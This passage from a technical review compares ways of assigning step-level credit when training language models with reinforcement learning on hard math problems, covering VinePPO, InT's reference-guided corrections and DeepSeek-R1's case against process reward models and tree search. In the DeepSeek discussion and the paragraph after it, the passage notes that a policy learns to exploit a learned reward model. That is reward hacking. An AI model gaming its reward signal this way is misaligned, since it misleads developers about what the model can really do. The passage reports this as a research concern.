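The experiments give reason for caution about rollout credit on hard problems. The researchers sampled 32 continuations from several starting points on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts.

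| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 40 |
| Just before the first mistake | 31 |
| Just after the mistake | 29 |
| Just after the correction | 80 |

The mistake hardly changed the model's chance of success, because the model nearly always failed from the sound partial solution as well. VinePPO would therefore assign the mistake almost no negative credit, which is correct because the true step advantage under that policy is close to zero. But the policy learns nothing from such credit, and it would rarely have sampled the step it needed.

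*InT* reports that corrections raised the success rate from 0.0713% to 1.56%, a 22-fold increase. The 0.0713% figure is inconsistent with the table, because solving 29 of 334 problems at least once in 32 tries requires a success rate of at least 0.27%. Unless the two measures used different samples, the increase was less than sixfold.

*InT* also uses some continuations. It kept only corrections from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded, which left 1,076 of 4,048 problems. This filter ran once and took about 130,000 continuations, as many as VinePPO would sample in three or four iterations with eight-step responses. The filter is helpful but not essential, since without it the fine-tuned model in the smaller test solved 196 problems instead of 202. The reference solution matters much more. When the model had to propose corrections without one, it solved only 47 of the 334 problems.

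After reinforcement learning, accuracy on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level questions, was almost 14 points (five or six problems) higher than the starting model's. That gain includes any improvement GRPO would have produced without the corrections. The baselines include other ways of using reference solutions but no rollout method or process reward model. The researchers considered process reward models too expensive to train for this purpose and noted that no good ones were available for Qwen3.

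### Why DeepSeek set aside process rewards and tree search

The best-known argument against step-level credit comes from the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 paper, which lists process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three objections to process reward models: steps are hard to define in general reasoning; the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale; and a policy will learn to exploit a learned reward model, while retraining that model complicates training. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers but not worth their extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues cite the difficulty of judging unfinished reasoning as a reason for using only final-answer rewards.

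Later work has a good answer to the objection about defining steps. SPO's segments can end in the middle of a sentence, and their credit is still meaningful because it depends only on the values before and after the segment. Sampling continuations during training also avoids the other two objections because a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to judge whether a step is correct and the policy has no learned score to exploit. The objection about exploitation still applies to process reward models, since the minimum form of Cheng and colleagues only delayed the problem.

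DeepSeek's tree search followed AlphaGo more closely than TreeRL or SPO-tree does. The model split its answers into parts, and a trained value model guided the search. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, so DeepSeek limited the branches at each node, but this left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also could not train the value model well enough for repeated rounds of improvement.

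The newer tree methods drop the value model and use a program to grade every leaf. Their goal is more modest, to compare a few samples from the current policy rather than search for the best solution. Their results show that a tree can supply usable credit, which DeepSeek's experiment did not test, but they don't show that search alone can keep improving a model.

Later work has done the least to answer the objection about compute. DeepSeek's model had 671 billion parameters, while the reinforcement learning experiments with continuations described here used models of at most 30 billion. The DeepSeek-R1 paper says that the failures it reports don't prove these approaches can't work.
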